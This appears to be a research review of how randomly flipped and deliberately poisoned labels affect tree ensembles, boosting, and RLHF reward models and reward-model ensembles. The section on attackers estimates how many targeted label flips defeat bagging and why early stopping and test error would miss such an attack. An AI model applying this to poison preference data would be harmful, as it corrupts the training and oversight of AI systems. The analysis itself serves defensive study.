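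Dietterich chose the nine data sets because at least two of the methods had already differed on them, so these counts may show larger contrasts than they would for randomly selected data sets. Dietterich also flipped the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test labels were wrong at the same rate as the training labels. With two classes and 20% flips, this shrinks any true difference in error to 60% of its size, so some methods counted as tied may really differ.

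Dietterich also measured how much weight AdaBoost gave to the flipped examples. In a set of thyroid records, 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20%) had flipped labels. Those examples soon held half of the total weight, the share that AdaBoost's update rule implies if the trees keep misclassifying them. Many of the individual trees then had error rates around 45%, little better than guessing.

The last column of the table is relevant to seed ensembles because every randomised tree trains on every flipped label, as every member of a seed ensemble does. Randomisation lost to bagging on five of the nine data sets at 5% flips and on six at 10%, and won on only one. Dietterich's explanation, which he considered plausible but hard to verify, is that each bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the examples, including some of the flipped ones, and that a tree changes a good deal when a flipped example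 is missing. Bagged trees therefore disagreed more as the noise increased, which helps a vote, while randomised trees did not. Randomisation still had no losses to AdaBoost at 20% flips and beat a single tree on five data sets, so a vote can help even when all its members share the flipped labels. This may not hold for neural networks that differ only in their random starting point, since choosing among 20 splits at every node probably makes the members differ much more.

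In the paper that introduced random forests, Breiman ran a similar test, changing 5% of the training labels and leaving the test labels alone. Averaged over nine small data sets, AdaBoost's error rose by 21% relative to its original value. The error of standard random forests rose by 2%, and that of a variant that splits on random combinations of features rose by 5%. On a set of bacterial proteins, the error of all three methods rose by about 8%.

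These are relative increases, which make the harm to AdaBoost look larger than it was. The largest, 48.9%, was on the voting records of members of the US Congress. AdaBoost had misclassified only 4.8% of them before the labels were flipped, so its error rose by about 2.3 percentage points. Breiman counted the diabetes data among the least affected, with a relative increase of 6.8%, but the error there started at 26.6% and so still rose by 1.8 points. Breiman called the effect "curiously data set dependent", but part of that variation comes from reporting relative increases.

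### What happens at 30%

In *Vote-boosting ensembles*, Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2016) tested higher flip rates on 23 two-class data sets. They flipped only training labels, built ensembles of 501 trees and repeated each experiment on 100 splits of the data. The table gives the average test error over 22 of the data sets, excluding Adult, a set of census records.

| Flip rate | Bagging | Random forest | AdaBoost |
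|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.1% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| 30% | 24.3% | 22.0% | 26.7% |

Flipping the first 10% of labels raised the error of bagging and forests by less than two points each. Going from 20% to 30% raised each error by more than five points, and by then their errors had nearly doubled. AdaBoost started a point ahead of bagging and ended about two and a half points behind, a smaller gap than its reputation for sensitivity to label noise would suggest. For bagged trees and forests, it therefore matters a great deal whether a preference data set has 10% or 30% of its labels wrong.

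Even with 30% of labels flipped, AdaBoost did much better than bagging and forests on some data sets. On chess endgames its error was 5.5%, compared with 22.4% for bagging and 10.2% for forests. In the same order, the errors were 2.5%, 12.0% and 14.4% on molecules, and 10.3%, 16.5% and 14.3% on emails. AdaBoost also won by a smaller margin on telescope readings. These four have the largest training sets of the 22. AdaBoost probably did better on them because Sabzevari and colleagues pruned its trees but grew those for bagging to full depth, choosing the kind that worked best for each method. With more data, the leaves of a pruned tree can hold more examples, so correct labels are more likely to outvote flipped ones, while the leaves of a fully grown tree stay small. Some of the apparent difference between bagging and boosting may therefore come from leaf size.

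### Boosting with a different loss or different weights

LogitBoost limits the weight of any single example, and RobustBoost goes further by no longer fitting examples it seems unlikely to classify correctly. Freund compared both with AdaBoost on an artificial problem with 20 random features, in which the class depends on the sum of the first five. The base classifiers were single-split trees (stumps). With 10% of labels flipped, AdaBoost got 11.5% of the true labels wrong, LogitBoost 7.1% and RobustBoost 4.3%. With 20% flipped, the errors were 15.6%, 11.2% and 6.5%. Freund gave RobustBoost some advantage by setting its error goal just above the true flip rate, which a practitioner would not normally know.

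Cheamanunkul and colleagues removed the need for this knowledge. Their procedure starts with an error goal of zero and raises it slightly whenever the algorithm's clock stalls. They tested it on 1,600 artificial examples built to Long and Servedio's design. With 30% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost and LogitBoost each misclassified 24% of cases when scored against the true labels, while BrownBoost misclassified 9% and RobustBoost 12%.

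The gains on real data were much smaller. Cheamanunkul and colleagues measured them by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On satellite images with 1,126 training examples and 20% of labels flipped, AdaBoost reached 0.946 and LogitBoost 0.942, against 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.966 for RobustBoost. With 4,504 training examples and no flips, AdaBoost and LogitBoost did better, both reaching 0.983, against 0.977 for BrownBoost and 0.976 for RobustBoost. On a set of face images, all four methods stayed above 0.997 in every condition, so there was almost no room for improvement. Giving up on hard examples seems to reduce the area under the curve slightly when the labels are right, and it helps most on data designed to make the other methods fail.

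Another approach is to include estimates of how often labels are wrong in the boosting loss. *Boosting in the presence of label noise* (Bootkrajang and Kabán, 2013) introduces rBoost, whose loss for each example is a weighted mixture of AdaBoost's loss for the recorded label and its loss for the opposite label. The weights come from the estimated flip probability of each class. If these probabilities are 30% for one class and 0% for the other, an example from the first class contributes 0.7 exp(−m) + 0.3 exp(m), where m is its margin. This mixture also penalises very confident agreement with the recorded label.

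The tests covered seven data sets with symmetric flips, which affect both classes equally, and asymmetric flips, which affect one class more than the other. At 30% symmetric flips, AdaBoost had an average error of 19.1% and rBoost 18.9%, so the new loss made almost no difference. At 30% asymmetric flips, AdaBoost had an average error of 27.3%. rBoost had 27.2% when it had to estimate the flip rates from the data, and 22.0% when it was given the true rates. A few verified labels can largely make up for not knowing the flip rates. On one artificial data set, 20 examples with verified labels reduced the error from 23.8% to 15.7% in a version of rBoost whose base classifiers also allowed for flips.

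Nishimori and colleagues showed that presenting responses in random order evens out flips that favour one position, so the symmetric result is more relevant to preference pairs.

AdaBoost used logistic regression as its base classifier in these experiments, and its average error rose only from 17.7% to 19.1% when the rate of symmetric flips increased from 10% to 30%. The error of GentleBoost, a more conservative variant that Bootkrajang and Kabán ran with small trees, rose from 16.9% to 21.1%. Presumably a linear classifier is too rigid to isolate individual flipped examples, however much weight AdaBoost gives them. AdaBoost's sensitivity to flips therefore depends partly on the base classifier.

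Sabzevari and colleagues propose vote-boosting, which sets each example's weight without using its label, so a flipped label can't attract weight merely because the ensemble contradicts it. After each round, the method counts the current trees' votes on each example. One parameter determines whether the next tree concentrates on examples that divide the vote or on those that nearly all trees classify alike, and at the neutral value of 1 the method is the same as bagging. Over the same 22 data sets, the average error of vote-boosting with random trees rose from 11.5% without flips to 19.8% with 30% of labels flipped, the smallest increase of the four methods. At that rate, it was significantly better than AdaBoost on 19 of the 23 data sets and worse on two, and better than random forests on 11 and worse on one.

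Sabzevari and colleagues chose the parameter value that performed best in cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The chosen value fell as the flip rate rose. On the emails, it was 20 without flips, which strongly emphasises contested examples. At flip rates of 20% and 30%, it was 0.25, which favours examples that the trees agree on, nearly the opposite of what boosting normally does.

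### XGBoost and LightGBM

Most people who use boosted trees today use gradient boosting programs such as XGBoost or LightGBM. For classification, these usually minimise the logistic loss, which limits the influence of each example, and each new tree makes only a partial correction. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues, 2024) studied how XGBoost treats wrong labels during training. One of its data sets describes 13,611 beans of seven varieties. With 10% of the labels wrong, the model mostly predicted the true variety of the mislabelled beans in early rounds, then gradually fitted the errors. When the errors were spread evenly over the other six varieties, predictions of the wrong label took about 95 rounds to become as common as predictions of the true one. This took about 60 rounds when all the errors for a variety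 went to one other variety. A preference label has only one wrong value, so the 60-round case is the better guide to reward models.

These results suggest stopping training early. When Eisenbürger and colleagues stopped training XGBoost once the loss no longer improved enough, it misclassified 14.1% of the Adult census records at 30% flips (85.9% accuracy). On a smaller version of the same data, Sabzevari and colleagues measured errors of 20.3% for bagging and 17.8% for random forests at that flip rate, and 13.6% for random forests without flips. The comparison is rough because the two studies split the data differently and Eisenbürger and colleagues ran each setting only once. But the gap is large enough to suggest that gradient boosting with early stopping can tolerate random flips better than bagged trees do, at least on a data set of this size.

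Detecting wrong labels and removing or correcting them did not reliably add to this. On the census data with 30% of labels flipped, the detection methods judged more than 98% of the labels correctly, but removing or relabelling the flagged ones changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On a forest cover dataset, about 40% of the labels that one method flagged were correct, and every form of removal or relabelling reduced accuracy, from 76.9% to between 72.6% and 74.6%.

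*Robust-GBDT* (Luo, Quan and Xu, 2023) changes the loss instead. Part of its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary logistic loss. When p = 0.01, using q = 0.5 instead of the logistic loss lowers the loss from 4.6 to 1.8 and the size of its gradient with respect to the score from 0.99 to 0.10, so a label with such a low probability has a tenth of its usual influence. Christiano and colleagues' change to their reward model's loss has a similar effect.

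Luo and colleagues ranked eight methods from 1 (best) to 8 on 15 two-class data sets, at flip rates from 0% to 40%. XGBoost and LightGBM had average ranks of 1.7 and 2.0 with the new loss, and 3.4 and 3.7 in their ordinary versions. LogitBoost, random forests, AdaBoost and bagging all averaged between 5.7 and 6.5. These averages pool all the flip rates, including zero, so they don't show which methods lost the least to flips. XGBoost could rank above bagging simply because it was more accurate without flipped labels.

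The experiments only partly support the common summary that bagging resists label noise and boosting does not. Bagged trees and forests lose little accuracy at flip rates up to about 10% and much more at 30%. AdaBoost with trees usually loses more, though not on every data set. Boosting can match or beat bagging under random flips if its loss limits the influence of contradicted labels, if its weights ignore the labels, or if training stops before the trees fit the errors. Reward models usually share the first and last of these features, because the Bradley-Terry loss limits the influence of any one pair and developers commonly train for a single pass.

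### When an attacker chooses the examples

There is much less evidence on deliberate corruption. All the experiments described above flipped labels at random, even where the flip rate differed between classes. Bootkrajang and Kabán warn that malicious noise may need different treatment.

*Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) is the paper usually cited for bagging as a defence. Biggio and colleagues argue that poisoned training examples behave like outliers, and that bagging reduces the influence of outliers because many bootstrap samples leave a given one out. Sampling the most unusual examples less often should reduce it further. They tested the idea on a spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites, and called the results preliminary but promising. However, the attackers in those tests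 supplied specially crafted examples, whereas flipping a label leaves the texts unchanged, so a flipped preference pair need not look unusual. The study therefore provides little evidence about flipped preference labels.

Bagging leaves some examples out of each tree's training sample, but this protection also weakens quickly as more labels near a target are flipped. If one nearby example is flipped, about 37% of the trees are trained without it. If five are flipped, only 0.7% of the trees are trained without any of them. The trees then depend on the majority of nearby labels. Suppose that 15 labels bear on the target and always share a leaf. If six of them are flipped, the flipped labels form a majority in about 18% of bootstrap samples, and the vote of many trees is right. If nine are flipped, they form a majority in about 74% of samples, and the vote is wrong. A single tree trained on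 all 15 labels would give the same two answers, so in this simplified case bagging does not raise the number of flips that an attacker needs. Keeping each flipped label away from most of the trees would require training the trees on separate parts of the data.

The experiments by Luo and colleagues come somewhat closer to an attack than the others because, in two-class data, they flipped the chosen percentage of the smaller class and then an equal number of labels in the larger class. One of their data sets, of shellfish measurements, has about 130 examples in the larger class for each one in the smaller. At a nominal flip rate of 40%, only 0.6% of all its labels changed, yet 40% of the labels recorded for the rare class were wrong. LightGBM and XGBoost, both with the new loss, still ranked first and second on that data set over the five flip rates. This is mildly encouraging, but the examples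 to flip were chosen at random and most labels in the rare class were still correct, whereas an attacker would push the local flip rate above one half.

The remedies that help boosting against random flips also look weaker in that situation. Early stopping works because random errors share no pattern that the first trees could learn, but XGBoost might well learn early from flips that all favour one kind of response. Cross-validation on the corrupted data would reward a model for reproducing the attacker's labels. If 300 of 100,000 examples bear on the target, a random set of 20 verified examples has only a 6% chance of including one of them. With the same proportion in the test data, a completely successful attack would change average test error by at most 0.3 percentage points, so that measure would not reveal the attack either.

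## Reward models trained on randomly flipped preferences

How much an ensemble can help depends on how much random flips hurt a single reward model. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured this by flipping labels in four public preference data sets and training reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance is unaffected until the flip rate reaches 30% to 40%, but their figures suggest that the reward models are less robust than that.

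### How much accuracy a single model loses

The table shows each model's accuracy when 30% of the training preferences were flipped, as a percentage of its best accuracy. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of conversations that raters compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback contains synthetic comparisons, LMSYS contains votes from public chatbot contests, and SafeRLHF contains comparisons about safety.

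| Data set | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

These losses are larger than they look because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing keeps 71% of it. A model that keeps 95% of the best accuracy has then lost about a sixth of the lead over guessing, and one that keeps 78.9% has lost about three quarters of it.

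Larger models were not reliably more tolerant of flipped labels. Llama2-7B did worst on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, behind models a small fraction of its size. The chat version did better on both, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it depended less on that dataset's labels.

Flipped labels increase the amount of data needed, which explains some of these losses. On SafeRLHF, doubling the training set improved accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. In theory, a 30% flip rate multiplies the data needed by 6.25, or about 2.6 doublings, so it should lower accuracy by roughly 6% to 12%. The measured losses were 6% to 15%. The same reasoning fails on HH-RLHF, where 10% to 25% of the data was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, yet a 30% flip rate lowered accuracy by up to 21%.

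In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs and trained two kinds of reward model for a single pass. (This is not the Wu who led the work on preference poisoning.) The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a network for analysing text with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. At 50% the labels carry no information and accuracy is at chance, so 17.4 points was the model's whole lead over guessing.

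Dividing each loss by that lead puts the reward model and the trees on the same scale. The tree columns below show the same calculation for the average errors that Sabzevari and colleagues measured on 22 data sets, again assuming that guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Flip rate | DeBERTa | Bagged trees | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% | 14% | 14% | 12% | 22% |
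| 30% | 26% | 30% | 27% | 39% |

By this measure, one reward model tolerated random flips about as well as several hundred bagged trees. (Wrong labels in the HH-RLHF test set shrink all measured differences by the same factor, so they don't affect the shares.) The comparison is rough, because DeBERTa had far more training examples than the trees did in most of those data sets. Still, it suggests that under random flips, ensembling would help reward models less than it helps trees. Bagging repairs much of the damage that flipped labels do to fully grown trees, but a reward model trained for a single pass suffers less damage.

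### Accuracy and reward margin

The reward margin, the difference between two responses' scores, can shrink a great deal while accuracy barely changes, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Wu fitted a curve to the average margin on test pairs and estimated that the margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in the predicted probabilities, which clustered closer to 50% as the flip rate rose. The two studies therefore differ more in how they describe the result than in what they found. Shen and colleagues call the data sets "extremely noise invariant" because the order of the responses mostly stays the same, while Wu warns of hidden damage because the margin shrinks.

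The formula for random flips predicts some shrinkage. If a reward model reproduces the recorded preferences exactly, its margin halves at 25% flips on pairs where raters are nearly evenly split, at 22% where 80% of raters agree, and at 15% where 95% agree. DeBERTa's margin halves at a flip rate within this range. Gemma-2-2B's halves at a higher rate, and the formula doesn't explain why a better model's margin would take more than 25% flips to halve. The estimate is based on three training runs at each of five flip rates, so the choice of curve may account for part of the excess. These two models are too little evidence to conclude that larger reward models are safer, especially since the result for Llama2-7B points the other way.

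The flip rates also understate the number of wrong labels, because HH-RLHF already contained errors. Wu puts the original error rate at 10% to 15%. If 12% of labels were already wrong and random flips hit 16.3%, about 24% would be wrong afterwards (a few flips correct an existing error). The original error rate could be higher, because researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF raters on only about 63% of pairs. If both groups made independent errors equally often, each would have to be wrong about 24% of the time to disagree that much, though some of the disagreement is presumably a difference in taste.

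If flips simply halve every score, the smaller margins do no harm in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling this penalty, and a developer can undo it by rescaling the scores. Comparing margins across models is risky, since a model can have small margins merely because all its scores are small.

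Two kinds of shrinkage are harder to undo. Random flips compress strong preferences more than weak ones, so no single rescaling restores them all. They also shrink the margin between two responses without necessarily shrinking the random error in the scores, so that error can more easily reverse the responses' order. Wu counted such reversals by comparing each DeBERTa model with one trained on the original labels. The two models ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently at 10% flips, 20.4% at 30%, and 43.7% at 50%.

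Most of these reversals don't affect accuracy because they cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 0.9 points and 11.3% of pairs reversed, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The flips did not cause all of these reversals, since two models trained on the original labels in different orders would also disagree on some pairs. Averaging several models should reduce the random part of the error, but not the shrinkage of the margin.

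Wu also tested how flipped labels affect best-of-64 selection. The language model Gemma-3n-E4B generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each DeBERTa reward model selected the response it scored highest. Wu then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that same model also made the selections, its score for the selected response was 0.335 higher than for a random response. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and it disappeared at 50%.

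The result at 50% is unsurprising. The gain without flips is somewhat inflated, because the same kind of model, trained on the same labels, both picked and judged the answers. A mistake they share, such as a bias toward long answers, would count as an improvement. Wu notes that scores from every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, rose as n grew. This is not evidence that selection is working, because the highest of 64 draws tends to exceed the highest of 8 even when the scores are random numbers.

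A damaged reward model may still follow crude signals such as length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 without added flips and 0.29 at 30% flips. At 50% flips, where the labels carry no information about which response is better, a rank-based version of the correlation reached 0.39. The labels could not have taught the model to order responses partly by length. This tendency presumably came from the pretrained network, in which case ensemble members that start from the same network may well share it.

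A developer who tracks only accuracy is unlikely to notice that 10% of the preference labels are flipped. McNemar's test, which compares two models on the pairs that only one of them gets right, detected 10% flips in 64% of comparisons with a model trained on unflipped labels, and 20% flips in all of them. But the test requires a model trained on labels known to be clean, and a developer who suspects the labels doesn't have one.

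Calibration can also mislead. A reward model is calibrated if the responses it favours with 70% probability win 70% of the time. For a Llama2-7B-chat model trained on UltraFeedback, Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of labels cut the average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. The flips had made the model less overconfident. They point out that a model that always predicts 50% would have no calibration error in their test.

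### Flips on close calls and on clear pairs

Wu ranked the training pairs by reward margin and flipped either the 30% with the smallest margins (close calls) or the 30% with the largest (clear preferences). Flipping the close calls nearly eliminated the average margin on test pairs for both DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B, while flipping the clear preferences left it largely intact. Compared with the model trained without flips, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently after the flips on close calls and 23% after the flips on clear preferences.

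Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, so the labels on close calls were consistently backwards, and a model can learn a reversed rule from them. A rater who cannot tell two responses apart picks the wrong one about half the time, and a model learns nothing from such random labels. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict the idea that errors on close calls are comparatively benign.

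The mild effect of flipping the clear pairs is harder to explain. Suppose the true differences between responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each pair initially contributes to the training signal in proportion to its difference. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest differences would cancel the whole signal, because those pairs supply 51% of it. Flipping the 30% with the smallest differences would leave 82% of the signal, and flipping 30% at random would leave 40%. This simple calculation therefore predicts the opposite of what Wu found.

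To study memorisation, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a data set, with each preference pair in 20 subsets and absent from five. For each pair, they compared the probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the recorded preference with the probability that the other five gave. A large gap means that the models fitted the pair without learning a general rule that covers it.

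One of their data sets, PRISM, includes raters' scores for each response. The further apart the two scores, the better the models fitted the pair after training on it. On pairs the models had not trained on, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. The models seem to have gained large margins on clear pairs without learning much from them that applied to other pairs. If the same is true of HH-RLHF, flipping the clear pairs would do limited harm to predictions on new pairs. That would still not explain why the close calls matter so much, and raters' scores are not the same as a model's margins. Until someone repeats the experiment, Wu's contrast is weak evidence for deciding which labels to protect.

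In the memorisation study, pairs that the models got right only after training on them were rare. Many of these pairs went against a simple rule of thumb, such as that the longer or more compliant response is better. In PRISM, their preferred responses were often very brief, sometimes a single word. A random flip often produces such a pair, because it records a short or unhelpful response as the winner. The model can then either leave the flipped pair unfitted or fit it while still following the rule of thumb on new pairs.

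Either outcome would help explain why accuracy holds up so well under random flips. It would also fit the growing correlation with length in Wu's experiment, since a reward model can still learn a rule as simple as "longer is better" when flips obscure subtler signals. The evidence is indirect because Verhoeven and colleagues added no flips of their own. They found the same reliance on features peculiar to the data, such as which language model had written a response. An ensemble whose members all train on that data would probably rely on those features too.

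### Smaller data sets and other loss functions

Much of the noise tolerance measured on HH-RLHF may come from the dataset's large size. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested noise on HelpSteer2, which has fewer than 9,000 training pairs. HelpSteer2's raters marked each preference on a seven-level scale from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). The researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model for five passes with a loss that uses all seven levels. The model learns cut-off points for the difference between the two responses' scores, and the interval a pair falls into gives its predicted level.

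They replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random instead of flipping them. If a pair has a clear preference, a random level points the right way three times in seven, the wrong way equally often, and indicates a tie one time in seven. A replaced label therefore carries no information about direction, just like a label flipped with 50% probability, so replacing a quarter of the labels is comparable to flipping 12.5% at random. The last two columns use this conversion and give the average score on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons on which guessing scores about 0.5.

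| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 |

The model lost about 11% of its lead over guessing at a flip rate of 12.5%, and a quarter of it at 25%. DeBERTa lost 5% at a comparable flip rate of 10% and did not lose a quarter until nearly 30%. One would expect a difference in this direction, because five passes over a small data set give a model more chances to memorise wrong labels. But the scores are somewhat erratic. On the reasoning questions, the model scored 0.619 with half the labels replaced and 0.724 with three quarters replaced, so small differences in the averages mean little.

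In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Performance hardly changed even when they moved every label, which they cite as evidence of robustness. But moving a label by one level can at most turn a slight preference into a tie, so the test does not show how robust the loss is to flipped preferences.

Other changes to a single reward model help with noise directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model computes its score. An ordinary reward model multiplies a long list of internal features by a list of weights, and both can take any value. The paper replaces both lists with non-negative random quantities and adds a penalty that keeps most of them close to zero. The penalty outweighs the benefit of using a feature that helps to fit only a few odd labels.

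Both versions were trained from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B-it on 40,000 comparisons, with noise in 10% to 40% of the labels. The new version did better throughout. At 40% noise it beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by up to 16.7% and roughly matched an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% noise. The 16.7% was the largest gain on any of several test sets, so the typical gain was smaller. Still, changing a single model recovered much of the performance lost to noise. Beating an ordinary reward model under random flips is therefore fairly weak evidence for an ensemble, and a single model with stronger regularisation would be a fairer comparison.

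### Boosted trees as reward models

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct test of boosted trees on preference data. For every prompt in two data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, a language model wrote ten responses. They repeated this with six language models. Another model, Gemma-2B, turned each response into an embedding, and an existing reward model supplied the preferences. They then trained three reward models on 40,000 comparisons of embeddings:

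- a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss;
- a small neural network that classifies each response as a winner or a loser;
- LightGBM, the boosted-tree program, on the same classification task.

Each reward model chose the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and the reward model that had supplied the preferences scored the choice. As the error rate in the labels rose from 5% to 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less than the Bradley-Terry network's, though the network was better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues also held the raters' reliability at an intermediate level and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. The classifiers did better than the network at every size.

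The neural classifier was also more robust than the Bradley-Terry network, although it contains no trees. Sun and colleagues included it to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the kind of model, and the objective evidently matters. Their conclusion covers both classifiers together and gives no reason to credit the boosted trees with any additional resistance. However, they used one default setting for LightGBM throughout, so the trees may have had room to improve.

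Sun and colleagues did not test boosted trees trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Boosted trees can pass both responses through the same model and compare the scores, the requirement that led Sun and colleagues to regard a neural network as the only workable choice for this loss. XGBoost, for example, offers a ranking objective that applies a logistic loss to the difference between two scores. Adding this experiment would mean that both kinds of model had been tested with both objectives. It would need little compute, since each run on stored embeddings took less than half an hour on a single processor core.

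Classification may tolerate errors better because its target is simpler and so easier to estimate when the signal is weak. The simulated raters chose the better response with probability σ(βd), where d is the true difference in scores and β sets how sharply they distinguish good from bad. This is the Bradley-Terry model with every score multiplied by β, so the Bradley-Terry network had the correct form at every error rate. The wrong labels weakened the signal but did not bias the network as random flips would. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry loss aims at accurate probabilities as well as the right order, which is potentially a harder task. If this explanation is right, the classifiers' advantage has little to do with recognising or outvoting wrong labels.

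The errors also fell mostly on close calls. With β = 0.5, the setting that gave 38% errors, the raters mislabeled pairs that differed by 0.5 about 44% of the time, but pairs that differed by 6 only 5% of the time. Random flips at the same overall rate would mislabel both kinds of pair 38% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how the three reward models would rank under random flips. It is even weaker evidence about an attacker, because no simulated rater tried to raise or lower the score of any particular response.

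Sun and colleagues reduce errors on close calls without trees or ensembles by letting raters compare responses to different prompts. Such responses usually differ more in quality, so raters are less likely to confuse them. If β is 1 and the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Comparing across prompts raises this to 72.5% if the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. In the experiments, reward models trained on such comparisons selected better responses, and the gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were alike. The method does not lower the rate of random flips, such as those from pressing the wrong button, because they are equally likely however different the responses are.

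## Ensembles of neural reward models under random flips

To protect against wrong labels, developers can combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models and hope that the errors cancel, or they can use the members to find suspect labels, correct or remove them, and train again. For these purposes, researchers have mostly tested seed ensembles, in which every member trains on every flipped label. Any protection must then come from members responding differently to the same errors.

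### Rules for combining scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. Researchers have mainly compared three ways of turning these into one score:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores;
- the variance-penalised mean, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, for some λ that the developer chooses.

The table applies them to three invented responses, with five members and λ = 0.5.

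| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, one member overrates it | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.01 |
| Bad, all members overrate it | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

If only the first two responses are available, the mean selects the bad one and the two cautious rules select the good one. If the third is available too, every rule selects it. But the cautious rules can also reject good responses. A random flip can make a member underrate a good response just as easily as overrate a bad one, and under the minimum a single low score is enough to reject the response.

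Taking the minimum score also works only if the ensemble members share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set. If one member scores every response 10 points below the others, the minimum is always that member's score, so the ensemble acts as a single model. The mean would still rank the responses as before. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding to the loss a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

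Another option is to give more weight to ensemble members that seem more confident. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) does this to limit the influence of outlying preferences. It measures a member's confidence by how far its internal representation of an input lies from a fixed reference distribution. However, a member that has memorised a flipped label may be confident in the wrong preference.

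### Five reward models with a quarter of the labels wrong

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of these rules under label noise. The researchers treated the preferences of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", as correct. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on these data for five passes.

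Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the full data set because earlier work on neural ensembles had found that members trained on less data perform worse. The models differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the examples, so this was a seed ensemble and not bagging.

They first used the ensemble for best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500. As n grows, the selected response's score from the trained reward models keeps rising, but its gold score may eventually fall, which is called overoptimisation. With 25% of labels wrong, selecting by the mean led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. All three rules still ended with higher gold scores than the average single model, by up to about 75% with wrong labels and about 30% without.

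The percentages are weak evidence that an ensemble helps more when labels are flipped, because a percentage gain depends on the single model's score. If flips lowered that model's gold score from 1.0 to 0.4, the same gain of 0.3 would count as 30% in the first case and 75% in the second. The disagreement between members is better evidence. The variance of their scores started much higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, although every member had trained on the same wrong labels. So random flips add errors that differ between members, which are the errors that averaging can reduce. Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

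Coste and colleagues also trained the language model against the ensemble with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Here the cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting language model was significantly worse.

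During PPO on the noisy data, the variance among the members grew about two and a half times when the reward was the ensemble's mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. With the mean as the reward, the language model was apparently drifting towards responses that some members overrated. The same thing happens in the second row of the table above.

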